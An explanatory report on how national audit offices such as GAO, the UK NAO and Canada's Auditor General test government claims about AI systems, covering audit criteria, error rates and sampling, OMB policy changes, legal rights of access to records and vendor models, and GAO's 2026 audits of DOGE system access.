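# Can National Audit Offices Verify Government Claims About AI?

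## What audit offices do and what governments claim about their AI

A national audit office independently checks how a country's government bodies spend money and whether their programmes work, and it usually reports to parliament. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) in taxation, benefits, health care and border control, and audit offices have begun to examine what governments say about these systems. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reported that the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects the country's taxes, had its own accuracy figures for its website chatbot, Charlie, including 70 per cent for one period. Auditors from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada asked Charlie six tax questions for *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) and got two accurate answers.

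### Audit offices and their neighbours

National audit offices are formally called supreme audit institutions. Examples include the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the UK National Audit Office (NAO), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada and the Netherlands Court of Audit. Their international association, INTOSAI, sets common standards. According to its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), every public audit has at least three parties: the auditor, the body responsible for the matter under audit, and the users of the report, who may be a legislature or the general public.

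In the UK the auditor is the Comptroller and Auditor General, an officer of the House of Commons who leads the National Audit Office (NAO) and is independent of government. A commission of MPs oversees the NAO and approves its budget. Another group of MPs, the Committee of Public Accounts, questions officials based on the NAO's reports. About 1,100 NAO staff certified 413 sets of accounts, published 61 value-for-money reports and supported 57 committee sessions, according to the office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). In some countries the audit institution is a court whose judges can issue binding decisions. The Netherlands Court of Audit, despite its name, is not such a court. In their audits, all four offices report findings and make recommendations, and leave it to parliament and government to act.

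Most of those 413 certificates came from financial audits, in which the auditor decides whether a body's accounts are free of material misstatement. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the body followed laws, rules or agreed terms. In a performance audit, which the British call "value for money" work, the auditor examines whether a public programme is economical, efficient and effective: whether it buys what it needs at a reasonable cost, gets a good return from those resources, and achieves its aims. The US standards add two concepts, and GAO's *Performance Audit Discussion* (2021) invites auditors to consider whether officials also provide services ethically and equitably.

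Financial and performance audits also differ in who does the measuring, which matters a good deal for AI. In a financial audit, the audited body does the measuring and the auditor tests its figures, which INTOSAI calls an attestation engagement. In a performance audit, the auditor normally does the measuring, which INTOSAI calls direct reporting. So an auditor given an agency's accuracy figure can examine how the agency arrived at it, or run a new test instead. The Canadian auditors did both with the telephone service of the agency they audited.

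Regulators and laboratories that evaluate AI models do work that looks similar to auditing. A regulator inspects the organisations it supervises for breaches of the law, and can often fine them or order them to stop. An audit office examines public bodies and acts mainly through its reports. A laboratory gives an AI model a set of tasks under controlled conditions and scores the output. The score applies only to the model, in the version tested. A performance audit covers the whole service around the model, including the staff who use its output, the data it receives, the contract and the cost. A service can be bad even when its model is good, and an auditor may reach a sound conclusion about the service without scoring the model.

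### One performance audit, in order

The audit in which Charlie appeared was mainly about telephones, but it is a good example of how the work runs.

The Canadian office selects audit topics for their significance. In this case, the agency had received more than 32 million calls in the 2024–25 fiscal year from people who could lose money if they were given a wrong answer. A statute may require an audit, or a legislature may request one, but audit offices have wide discretion over what they examine. In the UK, the Comptroller and Auditor General decides whether, when and how many value-for-money examinations take place, according to the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016). The office produces about 60 reports a year to cover the whole of central government, so most AI systems will never be the subject of one.

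The auditors next needed criteria, the standards against which they compare what they find. The Canadian office used seven and gave a source for each. One was that the agency provides accurate information to callers, which the auditors drew from the Income Tax Act and the agency's own Taxpayer Bill of Rights. The agency's managers acknowledged in advance that the criteria were suitable, which left them little basis for claiming later that the auditors had invented the standards.

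The auditors examined documents, analysed data and interviewed staff. They also made 167 calls to the agency between February and May 2025, listened to 153 recorded calls and reviewed 51 of the agency's own quality evaluations.

Auditors reach a finding by comparing the evidence with a criterion. In this case, the agents accurately answered 17 per cent of general questions about individual tax, 56 per cent of those about benefits and 54 per cent of those about business tax.

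Auditors discuss preliminary findings with the audited body before they publish, and the Canadian office obtained the Canada Revenue Agency's confirmation that the report was factually accurate. The agency replied publicly at a hearing of the parliamentary accounts committee on 23 October 2025. Its statement for the hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), accepts the findings but describes 167 calls as a small sample. The agency added that calls about a specific taxpayer's file, about 80 per cent of those it had evaluated, were 94 per cent accurate, and that the Auditor General had confirmed this. That confirmation was only partial, because in the auditors' sample of recordings, agents handled such calls accurately 93 per cent of the time for individual tax and 98 per cent for benefits, but only 71 per cent for business tax.

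Audit offices make recommendations where performance falls well short of the criteria. The auditors found that accuracy and completeness made up 9 per cent of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to schedule made up 45 per cent. They recommended giving accuracy more weight. The agency agreed and promised to review its evaluation framework by September 2026.

The last step is follow-up, in which the office checks what the audited body did. The 2025 audit was partly a follow-up. In 2017 the same office had recommended that the agency make its quality checks more effective to improve accuracy, and the agency had agreed to that too. An agency's agreement is therefore weak evidence that it has fixed anything. The government accepted or partly accepted 96 per cent of the NAO's recommendations in the six years to March 2025, but that figure does not measure how many it carried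 out.

### The limit on questioning policy

Section 6 of the *National Audit Act 1983* allows the UK's Comptroller and Auditor General to examine the economy, efficiency and effectiveness with which a department has used its resources, but does not entitle them to question the merits of the department's policy objectives. Similarly, the Canadian office may comment on how officials carry out a policy but not on whether the policy is a good one.

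Suppose a welfare department uses a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate. A British auditor can ask whether the model finds more fraud than random selection would, what it costs, and whether staff check its suggestions, but not whether the state should profile claimants at all, which is a matter for ministers and Parliament. Auditors can still examine safety and fairness under this restriction, because governments often include both in their own objectives. Once ministers have declared that the public sector will set an example in safe and ethical AI, an auditor can accept that aim and ask what they did to achieve it. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) took this approach and found that the aim had no implementation plan or performance metrics.

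### Five kinds of claim

Government statements about AI fall into five kinds, and each needs different evidence.

1. Existence claims: a system exists, or an official list includes it. Bodies that answered the NAO's survey in autumn 2023 reported 74 uses of AI already in operation.
2. Compliance claims: officials followed the rules. In the same survey, 24 of 32 bodies with AI in operation said they always or usually had a named person accountable for each use.
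3. Accuracy and safety claims: the system gives right answers or does no harm. The Canadian agency put a newer, generative version of Charlie at about 90 per cent accuracy in tests before its release.
4. Fairness claims: the system does not put some group at a disadvantage. A welfare department that declared its fraud model equally reliable for men and women would be making one.
5. Savings claims: the system saves money or time. The UK government announced in late 2023 that AI offered the public sector productivity benefits worth billions.

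Official statements often combine different kinds of claims. The British government's 2023 draft strategy promised "safe, responsible and transparent" use of AI, and an auditor has to separate the claims in such a phrase before testing any of them. "Transparent" might mean that departments publish records of their systems, which is easy to check, but "safe" is a claim about what the systems do, which is much harder to check.

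The survey figures in the first two examples are self-attestation, meaning statements that the bodies made about themselves without supporting proof. The NAO presented the 74 uses "as reported". Auditors have not always verified the numbers in their reports, so readers need to check where each number came from.

Savings claims are also hard to verify because a saving is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Officials behind the British estimate had judged that almost a third of civil service tasks were routine enough to automate, but the National Audit Office (NAO) found that they had not assessed feasibility or cost. More recently, the NAO's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) warned that promised productivity gains had not yet turned into substantial financial savings, in government or in business. Saving a few minutes on each of many tasks rarely frees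 a useful block of anyone's day, so a department's claim that AI reduces its spending can be wrong even if its staff work faster.

### Process evidence and outcome evidence

Process evidence is evidence that a procedure exists or that somebody followed it, such as a policy, a risk assessment or a monitoring plan. Outcome evidence is evidence of what the system did, such as measured error rates or checked answers. The National Audit Office's *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) describes planned questions about both, including how public bodies manage the risk of bias (largely process) and whether AI improves results (outcome).

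The Canadian telephone audit shows that an agency can use a quality procedure heavily and still overrate its answers by a wide margin. The agency reviewed more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25 and had reported accuracy and quality rates above 87 per cent since 2019, which is strong support for a compliance claim. But when the auditors checked a sample of those reviews, they found that the agency's evaluators had rated every business tax call accurate and complete. The auditors judged 90 per cent of those calls accurate and only 50 per cent complete. One evaluator had passed a call after assessing a single answer, and the other answers in it were wrong. This kind of check is close to re-performance, in which an auditor repeats a test to see whether it gives the reported result.

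Still, the 87 per cent and 17 per cent figures can both be roughly right, because they cover different sets of calls. The auditors asked only general questions, which make up around a fifth of the calls that agents answer. Most real callers ask about their own files, where agents do much better. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless readers know which cases it covers.

### Error rates and small samples

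A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many errors are of each kind. A fraud model can flag an honest claim (a false positive), which harms the claimant, or pass a fraudulent one (a false negative), which costs the treasury money.

In an invented case, 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. A model catches 80 of the frauds and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest claims. It classifies about 95 per cent of claims correctly, yet 495 of the 575 claims it flags are honest. A model that never flagged any claim would be correct 99 per cent of the time. For systems that look for something rare, an auditor therefore needs the rates of missed cases and false alarms as well as the overall accuracy.

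Sampling error is the other complication. A test may happen to include mostly easy or mostly hard questions, and the fewer the questions, the more this luck matters. If a system answers two of six questions correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 4 to 78 per cent. With 20 right out of 60, the interval narrows to roughly 22 to 47 per cent, and with 200 out of 600, to between 30 and 37 per cent. These ranges hold only if the tester drew the questions at random from those the public asks. Otherwise, the true uncertainty is larger.

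By this calculation, six questions were too few to refute the agency's figure of 70 per cent for Charlie, but they gave good reason to doubt it. The agency's complaint about the 167 telephone calls is weaker. If about 50 of them concerned individual tax, a result of 17 per cent is consistent with a true accuracy rate of roughly 8 to 30 per cent, and even 30 per cent would not meet a criterion of accurate answers.

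## How auditors turn "safe", "fair" and "accurate" into questions they can test

The Canadian auditors could mark a telephone answer right or wrong because tax law determines what a caller owes. Fairness has no comparable standard. Two officials can both read the same error rates correctly and still disagree about whether they are fair, so an auditor cannot report on fairness until somebody has defined what it requires. This problem came up in September 2020, when GAO brought 23 experts together to discuss the oversight of AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the audit framework that drew on the meeting, participants noted that bias and equity have no clear definition and that people interpret them differently in different settings.

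"Safe" is similarly difficult to test because every system carries some risk, so the auditor needs to know how much harm the agency is prepared to accept. The AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves that decision to each organisation. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a study of rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), point out that an organisation with a high tolerance for risk can therefore follow the guide and take few steps or none.

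"Accurate" is easier to test, but it still needs a standard. Seventy per cent accuracy would be useless in a passport reader but might be good enough in a tool that sorts incoming letters for staff to check.

### Where criteria come from

Auditors take their criteria from law, the government's own policy, or good practice they compiled themselves. INTOSAI's fundamental principles permit all three, provided the criteria suit the audit and readers can understand them.

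Law is the hardest standard to dispute, but legislators rarely write rules for a particular kind of software. GAO said in 2021 that US federal law specific to AI was largely still under development, which left auditors with older laws on privacy and discrimination. Policy is usually more detailed. A department can withdraw a written promise to test its models for bias, but while the promise stands, it has little basis to object when an auditor asks for the tests.

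Auditors use good practice to fill the gaps. The audited body may never have agreed to it, so auditors need to show where it came from. GAO counted a practice as "key" only if at least two independent sources described it as important for implementing an AI system. Its staff reviewed 68 publications, held 34 interviews and sent a draft to the experts from the forum for comment.

### Three frameworks for auditing AI

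The result was 31 practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under governance, GAO suggests asking whether the agency has defined how much risk it will tolerate. Under data, the auditor asks how well the data represent the people the system serves, and under performance, whether the system works differently for different populations. Under monitoring, the auditor asks whether the agency has decided how much "drift" is acceptable. Drift is a change since training in the incoming data or in how those data relate to the predictions.

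For each practice, GAO lists documents to collect, points to check in them and people to interview. For several of the data practices, it also tells auditors to examine samples of the data. GAO tells auditors to run test cases through the model themselves for only one of the 31 practices. These tests check whether the results are reproducible and how many errors the model makes.

GAO also said that its framework does not set exact criteria or an acceptable level of performance, because these often depend on the system's purpose. INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability* therefore goes too far in calling the framework a benchmark for safety and fairness. An auditor who uses it will know to ask whether a fraud model treats groups differently, but will need another source to determine how large a difference is acceptable.

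The Netherlands Court of Audit published its own framework in January 2021, as part of an audit of the Dutch government's algorithms. Its five perspectives are governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. Auditors have long checked IT controls, such as access rights and back-ups, in other computer systems. These controls matter for AI too, because a fairness test result may not hold once somebody alters the model, and without a record the auditor may not know it was altered. So an auditor needs to ask who can change the algorithm. Under ethics, the Court asks whether citizens can understand how the government uses the algorithm and whether they know where to ask questions or lodge an objection.

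The Dutch office also joined those of Norway, Germany, the UK and Finland in writing a white paper and audit catalogue for machine learning, meaning systems that derive their rules from data. They published it in 2020 and updated it in 2023. Public auditors had little guidance on auditing machine learning, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, from the German audit office (Bundesrechnungshof), says the work draws on audits of conventional software projects, pilot audits of machine learning and scientific findings. The offices had few live cases to learn from. In *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, the UK's NAO said it was not coming across many models in government decision-making, though it expected more.

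GAO drew on the white paper for several points about data and models, and an auditor can turn each into a test. One is that developers should test a model on records that were not used to train it. If the training and test data share records, the model will score higher on the test than it would on new cases. The auditor can search for shared records and repeat the test without them. Complicated models are especially prone to fitting quirks of their training data, so the auditor can also check whether a simpler one does as well. Finally, the auditor can compare the make-up of the training data with that of the population served, and calculate accuracy separately for each demographic group.

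Some of these questions call for documents and others for measurement:

| What the auditor asks | Where the question comes from | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk will the agency tolerate? | GAO, governance | Documents, chiefly the risk management plan |
| Who can change the algorithm? | Netherlands Court of Audit, IT controls | Documents and access records |
| Do the training data represent the people served? | GAO, data | Measurement on a sample of the data |
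| Did the developers keep training and test data apart? | Five-office white paper | Documents, then a comparison of the two sets |
| Does the system perform differently for different groups? | GAO, performance; five-office white paper | Measurement |
| How much drift is acceptable? | GAO, monitoring | Documents, chiefly the monitoring plan |
| Has the system drifted further than that? | GAO, monitoring | Measurement over time |

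An agency's own test report falls in between, because it is a document about a measurement. For the question about different groups, GAO directs auditors to the agency's performance records, so an auditor can follow the framework and still rely on figures the agency produced.

### How good the evidence must be

US government auditors follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book. According to GAO's summary, auditors must obtain evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Appropriate evidence is relevant to the question, valid in that it measures what the auditor means to measure, and reliable in that it is consistent and can be checked. INTOSAI's international standards (the ISSAIs) use the same terms. Under the ISSAIs, auditors have enough evidence when it would persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable.

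GAO also sorts evidence by how auditors get it. Testimonial evidence is what people tell them, documentary evidence is existing records, and physical evidence is what they inspect or observe directly. An official's assurance that a model is fair is testimony, which a test report may support or contradict. If the auditor runs the model and records the output, the result is closest to physical evidence and relies least on what the agency says. It may still depend on the agency's data, and GAO warns that auditors must still check data even if they name its source.

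### "The system is fair", step by step

Suppose a US welfare agency states that its fraud model is fair to men and women. The auditor first needs a criterion, and for a time federal policy supplied one. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Biden administration memo, required agencies using AI that affected people's rights to test it in a real-world context and check whether its performance showed "significant disparities" across demographic groups.

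The auditor next chooses a measure, such as the share of honest claimants whom the model wrongly flags. OMB gave accuracy, precision and reliability as examples and left the choice open. Because the choice can affect whether the model passes, the auditor should make it before seeing any results and explain it.

The auditor also needs a threshold for how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Suppose the model wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest women and 4 per cent of honest men. It passes if the agency had decided to accept a gap of up to two percentage points, but fails if the agency had decided that no group's rate may exceed another's by more than a fifth, because the women's rate is a quarter higher. OMB put no number on "significant", so the auditor can look for a threshold in the agency's own documents, or propose one and ask managers to accept it before the test.

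The evidence has to meet the Yellow Book's standard:

- Sufficient: with 500 honest claimants of each sex, the model would have wrongly flagged 25 women and 20 men, a difference that chance could easily produce. The auditor would need several thousand of each.
- Relevant: the records should come from this agency's claimants and from the version of the model in use. A vendor's test on another state's claimants would say little.
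- Valid: the auditor must know which claimants were honest. If "honest" only means that nobody investigated them, the result partly measures how the agency chooses its investigations.
- Reliable: a second auditor with the same records should get the same rates.

The agency may also have no record of claimants' sex. Participants in GAO's forum said that some organisations avoid collecting such data because they fear liability under discrimination law. One participant suggested an easy check: if a body says it is concerned about gender discrimination but deliberately doesn't record gender, it isn't testing for it.

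### When the audited government changes the criterion

The criterion in this example was in force for about four months. OMB gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to comply. On 3 April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced the memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

OMB's 2024 text required agencies to note when their data included legally protected characteristics such as race or age, and to check whether the model could use other information as a proxy for them, as a postcode can be for race. Agencies had to test for disparities between groups and reduce any that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias". They also had to keep monitoring for discrimination after launch. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions.

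In 2025 OMB set seven minimum practices for "high-impact AI", its new term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. None of the seven requires agencies to compare performance across demographic groups, for example by calculating a separate error rate for women. An agency's impact assessment must still describe, "when applicable", any information in the data about protected classes, and must set out planned measures against expected harms such as unlawful discrimination. Agencies must also monitor their systems, "where feasible", for adverse impacts, including possible breaches of civil rights law.

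Under the new memo, agencies still had to test high-impact AI before using it, list their AI systems publicly and stop using any high-impact system that failed the minimum practices. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses this continuity, and Friedler and Selbst also found more of it than they had expected. The new memo is about a third shorter than the old one, and they accept that some of the cuts may be tidying. However, they think the weakening on discrimination was probably deliberate. The words "equity" and "bias" disappeared, and agencies now had to apply only "appropriate mitigations", which lets officials argue that whatever they did was appropriate. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo, so is not a neutral judge of its replacement, but anyone can check the two texts and see that the requirement to compare groups is gone.

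Suppose the welfare agency never measured the gap between men and women. In January 2025, an auditor could have reported this as a breach of federal policy. Under the new memo, the agency could truthfully state that it complied, and an auditor who checked only compliance would record an improvement even though the model had not changed.

Statutes are harder to change than memos, but a government can change how it interprets them. Friedler and Selbst describe an executive order in which President Trump rejected "disparate impact", the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, regardless of intent. They think the order is wrong about the law, but an agency that follows it will tell an auditor that unequal error rates alone are not discrimination.

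Agencies can also loosen the rules for individual systems. OMB's 2025 memo lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice if complying would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Limited pilots are exempt if they meet certain conditions. The officer must record the grounds for a waiver in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary, so an auditor can at least check whether the grounds are sound.

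Auditors may still use good practice as a criterion, whatever the current rules are. GAO works for Congress, so the White House cannot delete the question about different populations from GAO's framework. The Netherlands Court of Audit urged the Dutch government to turn the court's framework into practical quality requirements. That would give the criteria official standing, but it would also let ministers amend them.

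The agency can object that nobody required it to run the test. It can quote GAO's caution that not all of the practices apply to every AI system. It can add that the government had such a rule and chose to remove it, so an auditor who brings it back is questioning policy. That argument would be especially strong in the UK, where auditors may not question policy objectives. Canadian auditors usually get managers to accept the criteria in advance, but this helps only when managers are willing.

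This objection is much stronger against a verdict of "unfair" than against the measurement. The auditor can still report that the model wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest women and 4 per cent of honest men, cite the good practice behind the test, and let legislators decide whether the gap is acceptable. If the agency has publicly called the model fair, the auditor can ask what it meant and what evidence it had at the time.

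## What records and systems auditors can obtain

Auditors need a legal right to see the evidence an agency had for calling a model fair. The laws granting that right date from 1921 in the United States and 1983 in Britain, so auditors have to apply the words "record" and "document" to systems that legislators did not have in mind.

### The right to government records

Section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code authorises the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to obtain the agency records that the office needs for its audits, evaluations and investigations. Agencies must also give GAO the information it requires about their duties, activities and finances.

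If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, GAO can enforce its right in stages:

1. GAO writes to the head of the agency, stating its authority and its reason for wanting the record. The head has 20 days to reply, and must describe any record the agency is withholding and explain why.
2. If GAO still cannot inspect the record after those 20 days, it may report the refusal to the President, the director of OMB, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress.
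3. Twenty days after that report, GAO may sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can punish disobedience of its orders as contempt.

GAO therefore cannot reach a court until at least 40 days after its formal demand, and the case itself may take far longer.

GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another statute specifically bars it from seeing. The President or the director of OMB can also block a lawsuit by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations, but only for records covered by certain freedom of information exemptions, chiefly those for internal deliberations and law enforcement files. They must sign the certificate themselves and explain their reasons in full. GAO may still ask for most of these records, but the agency can refuse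 without risking a lawsuit.

In the UK, section 8 of the *National Audit Act 1983* gives the Comptroller and Auditor General access at all reasonable times to the documents he reasonably requires for a value-for-money examination. He may also require explanations from anyone who holds those documents or is accountable for them, so an official who hands over a technical file cannot refuse to explain it. Unlike the American law, section 8 sets out no timetable of demands and lawsuits.

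The British right covers only documents in the custody or under the control of the body under examination, with an extension for local authorities that the body funds. If a vendor keeps the test results for a department's fraud model on its own servers, the department does not have custody of them, though a contract that lets it demand them may give it control. A separate provision for financial audits, *Comptroller and Auditor General*, is wider. It gives access to documents relating to a department's accounts and places a duty on whoever holds them. Those documents are much more likely to include a vendor's invoices than its bias tests.

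### Records that a vendor holds

In the US, GAO's access to a vendor's records usually starts with the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for buying goods and services, has standard clauses that grant this access. One of them, *52.215-2 Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020), applies to negotiated contracts. It gives GAO the right to examine the vendor's "directly pertinent records involving transactions related to this contract" and to interview current employees about those transactions. Records include computer data, and the vendor must normally keep them available until three years after the final payment.

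Under section 716, GAO can subpoena people outside government, but only for records that a law or agreement already entitles it to see. It cannot subpoena an AI company simply because the company's records would be useful.

Officials designed the clauses for financial oversight. According to the Federal Register's *Information Collection; Examination of Records by Comptroller General and Contract Audit* (2025), contractors must retain these records so that auditors can oversee contracts, verify prices and check the costs that the government reimburses. It is therefore uncertain how much of an AI system the clauses let auditors examine. If the contract required the vendor to deliver a test report, GAO should have little trouble getting it. If the vendor tested its general product before the agency signed, it can argue that those tests are unrelated to transactions under this contract. GAO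 can reply that the agency paid for the accuracy that the tests were supposed to demonstrate.

GAO has a weaker case for obtaining the model's parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They are computer data, but a vendor could reasonably argue that they are the product itself and not a record of a transaction. The right to examine records also does not obviously include the right to run the vendor's software. And the clause does not require a vendor to create records it would not otherwise keep, so a vendor that never compared error rates between men and women would have no such comparison to give GAO.

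Agencies use a different clause when they buy a commercial product. *Examination of Records by Comptroller General and Contract Audit*, a statement justifying the paperwork the FAR requires, reports an average of 18,272 such contracts a year above the $350,000 threshold, compared with 8,057 negotiated contracts for things that are not commercial products. Either clause lets GAO examine the contractor's records, but the commercial one does not extend to subcontractors. If an agency buys a chatbot from a reseller and the model's developer is the reseller's subcontractor, GAO can examine the reseller's records but may find little in them about how the model works.

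The agency's contracting officer can have a wider right than GAO. Under the clause for negotiated contracts, if the vendor has to submit performance reports, the officer may examine the records behind them to check the reported data. An agency that required regular accuracy reports could use this right to check the vendor's figures. GAO could then ask the agency what it found or, if it hadn't checked, why not.

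Officials are now rewriting the FAR under a presidential order, as *Decoding the FAR Overhaul* describes. An auditor should therefore start with the clause in the signed contract, which may differ from the one in the current FAR.

### From documents to model parameters

Auditors can get access to an AI system in five steps, and each tends to require more cooperation than the last from whoever holds the system. Suppose a welfare department uses a model to flag suspicious claims, and says that the model is accurate and that a caseworker reviews every flag.

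Auditors start with documents and interviews. These can show that a department has a review policy and that somebody approved the model. They can also refute a claim about accuracy, for example if the department's test report gives a lower figure than its press release. They can rarely confirm such a claim, because auditors are relying on the department's measurements.

The next level of access is to logs and past outputs, which show what the model flagged, when, and what staff did about it. A log can show whether a caseworker opened the file before the department stopped the payment, which the policy cannot. If the auditor can also find out which claims were fraudulent, they can use past outputs to calculate the model's error rate on real cases. If the records include claimants' sex, the auditor can calculate separate rates for women and men.

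With black-box access, the auditor can give the system inputs and see its outputs, but not its code, data or parameters. The auditor can try cases missing from the logs, or change one detail of a claim and see whether the result changes. The findings apply to the cases tried and the version tested, and do not show how caseworkers use the output.

An auditor who has the code and data can repeat the department's accuracy test, look for overlap between the training and test data, and check whether the model uses information that the rules forbid.

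The last step is access to the model's parameters. With a copy of them, auditors can run the model on their own computers as often as they like and check that the version in use is the one the vendor tested. Reading the parameters explains little, because a large model may have billions of them and no single number corresponds to a rule.

| Step of access | Existence | Compliance | Accuracy and safety | Fairness | Savings |
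|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | Partly | Yes, for rules about approval and paperwork | Can refute, rarely confirm | Can refute, rarely confirm | Costs only |
| Logs and past outputs | Yes | Yes, for rules about use | Yes, if the auditor knows the right answers | Yes, if the records also identify the groups | Partly |
| Black-box queries | Partly | Rarely | For the inputs tried | For the inputs tried | No |
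| Code and data | Partly | Yes, for rules about design | Yes, by re-performance | Yes, if the data identify the groups | No |
| Model parameters | Confirm the version | Rarely | Allow more tests | Allow more tests | No |

Auditors with deeper access still need the earlier steps. An auditor with a complete copy of the model but no logs could not tell whether the department had ever used it. To test a savings claim, the auditor would also need records of spending and staff time from before and after the department introduced the model.

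### Similar questions, different access

Three audits that GAO published in 2026 show how much a finding depends on what auditors can access. They concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created by executive order in January 2025 to modernise federal software, and the teams that agencies set up to work with it. GAO asked which government systems those teams could enter and, in two of the audits, whether agencies had enforced their security rules. Auditors answer such questions mainly from accounts, permissions and logs. Although these audits were not about AI, auditors need the same evidence to find out who can change an algorithm.

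GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) covered the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law on collective bargaining. Two people served there as the DOGE team from 16 April to 25 July 2025 and asked for access to all seven of the board's human resources systems. Officials said they had approved access to two systems but the pair never collected their laptops. GAO examined the sign-in logs for the accounts the two people would have used to reach any of the systems. It found no sign-ins and reported no evidence of access.

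Even here, GAO could not verify what the two people would have been able to do, because the board had deleted the system accounts before GAO asked to see them. According to the board's paperwork, one of them could have created user accounts and purged documents in the system that holds personnel files. GAO's clean result covers only 16 April to July, so it neither supports nor refutes an allegation by a member of the board's IT staff that DOGE staff unlawfully entered the board's case management systems in March. GAO left that allegation to the board's inspector general.

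GAO had better access at the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes most federal payments. For *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), GAO's second report with that main title, the auditors read the tickets in which officials approved access. They then observed the systems to see which permissions each account actually had, examined logs of what the accounts did, and questioned security officers and database administrators. They selected 15 security controls but dropped one because they could not determine whether it applied.

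GAO reported that the bureau had fully implemented five of the other 14. A DOGE employee had mistakenly been given temporary power to create, modify and delete data in one payment system, though GAO found no sign of any changes. GAO could discover the mistake because it saw both the approval and the account. An employee had also sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval. GAO rated a control "not implemented" if the bureau gave no evidence of having carried it out.

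The third audit, GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published in September, went very differently. The auditors put similar questions to six agencies over 18 months. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Department of Education, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems between them. These agencies did not give GAO enough information to determine the extent of that access, such as whether team members could view personal information or modify data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to the questions about access.

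Evidence about security rules was just as incomplete. GAO reported that the Department of Education supplied rules of behaviour signed by five of its six team members and did not answer repeated requests for the sixth. The SEC showed that one team member had undergone a background check in 2017 but did not confirm that the result was favourable. NOAA and the two agencies that had not answered questions about access supplied nothing about their controls.

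*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) quotes GAO's report on why the agencies withheld records. The CFPB, the SEC and the Department of Education cited pending litigation or the nature of the information, and the CFPB also complained of an undue burden. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO could not conduct an audit at the request of a ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a congressional committee.

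GAO replied that it had ample authority to obtain the records and that none of these reasons reduced that authority. It had routinely obtained this kind of information from these and other agencies in earlier cybersecurity audits and kept it confidential.

The wording of the law gives NOAA's argument some support. Section 717 of the same title requires GAO to evaluate a programme when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks, but not when a single member asks. But the section also provides for evaluations on the Comptroller General's own initiative, so GAO can begin without a committee's request. Ranking members were also among those who requested the audit of the labour board, and the board gave GAO its logs.

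GAO also met refusals in a separate review of DOGE's personnel. It asked the Executive Office of the President for training records and financial disclosures and got no response. Ten of the 25 agencies GAO approached provided nothing or answered too late, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

When GAO cannot determine what access people had, it has not established whether the data were safe or misused. An agency can therefore benefit from withholding records. The Treasury bureau gave GAO access to its systems, and GAO published a list of nine controls that the bureau had not fully implemented. The Department of Veterans Affairs answered neither set of questions, so GAO could criticise its failure to respond but could not identify any faulty controls. Delay can also help an agency. DOGE's temporary organisation expired on 4 July 2026, almost three months before GAO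 published the six-agency report.

An agency could respond to an AI audit in the same ways. If it withheld a fraud model's logs, the auditor could report that nobody outside the agency had confirmed the model's accuracy, but could not say how often the model was wrong.

### When the agency does not hold the model

An agency may also be unable to give auditors access to a model because it does not have the model. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify. In the official inventory of federal AI systems, ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the app's models. Auditors who asked ICE for the models' code or parameters would therefore probably get nothing.

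The statement is still useful to an auditor. If ICE says the app is accurate, it must be relying on someone else's figures. The auditor can ask whose they are and whether ICE has seen the tests behind them. If the app counts as high-impact AI under OMB's 2025 memo, the auditor can also ask who carried out the required test, or whether an official granted a waiver.

ICE should also hold records of its own use of the app. The auditor can ask for the agreement under which ICE obtained the app, the instructions it gives officers, complaints, and any log of searches. A good log would show the photograph, the candidates the app returned, and what the officer did next. The auditor could then count how often the app named the wrong person in cases where fingerprints or documents later established the person's identity. Searches in which the app wrongly found no match would be harder to count, because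 officers may have had no reason to follow them up. The auditor could also ask to test the app on photographs of people whose identity is certain, which requires working access to the app but not ownership of the model.

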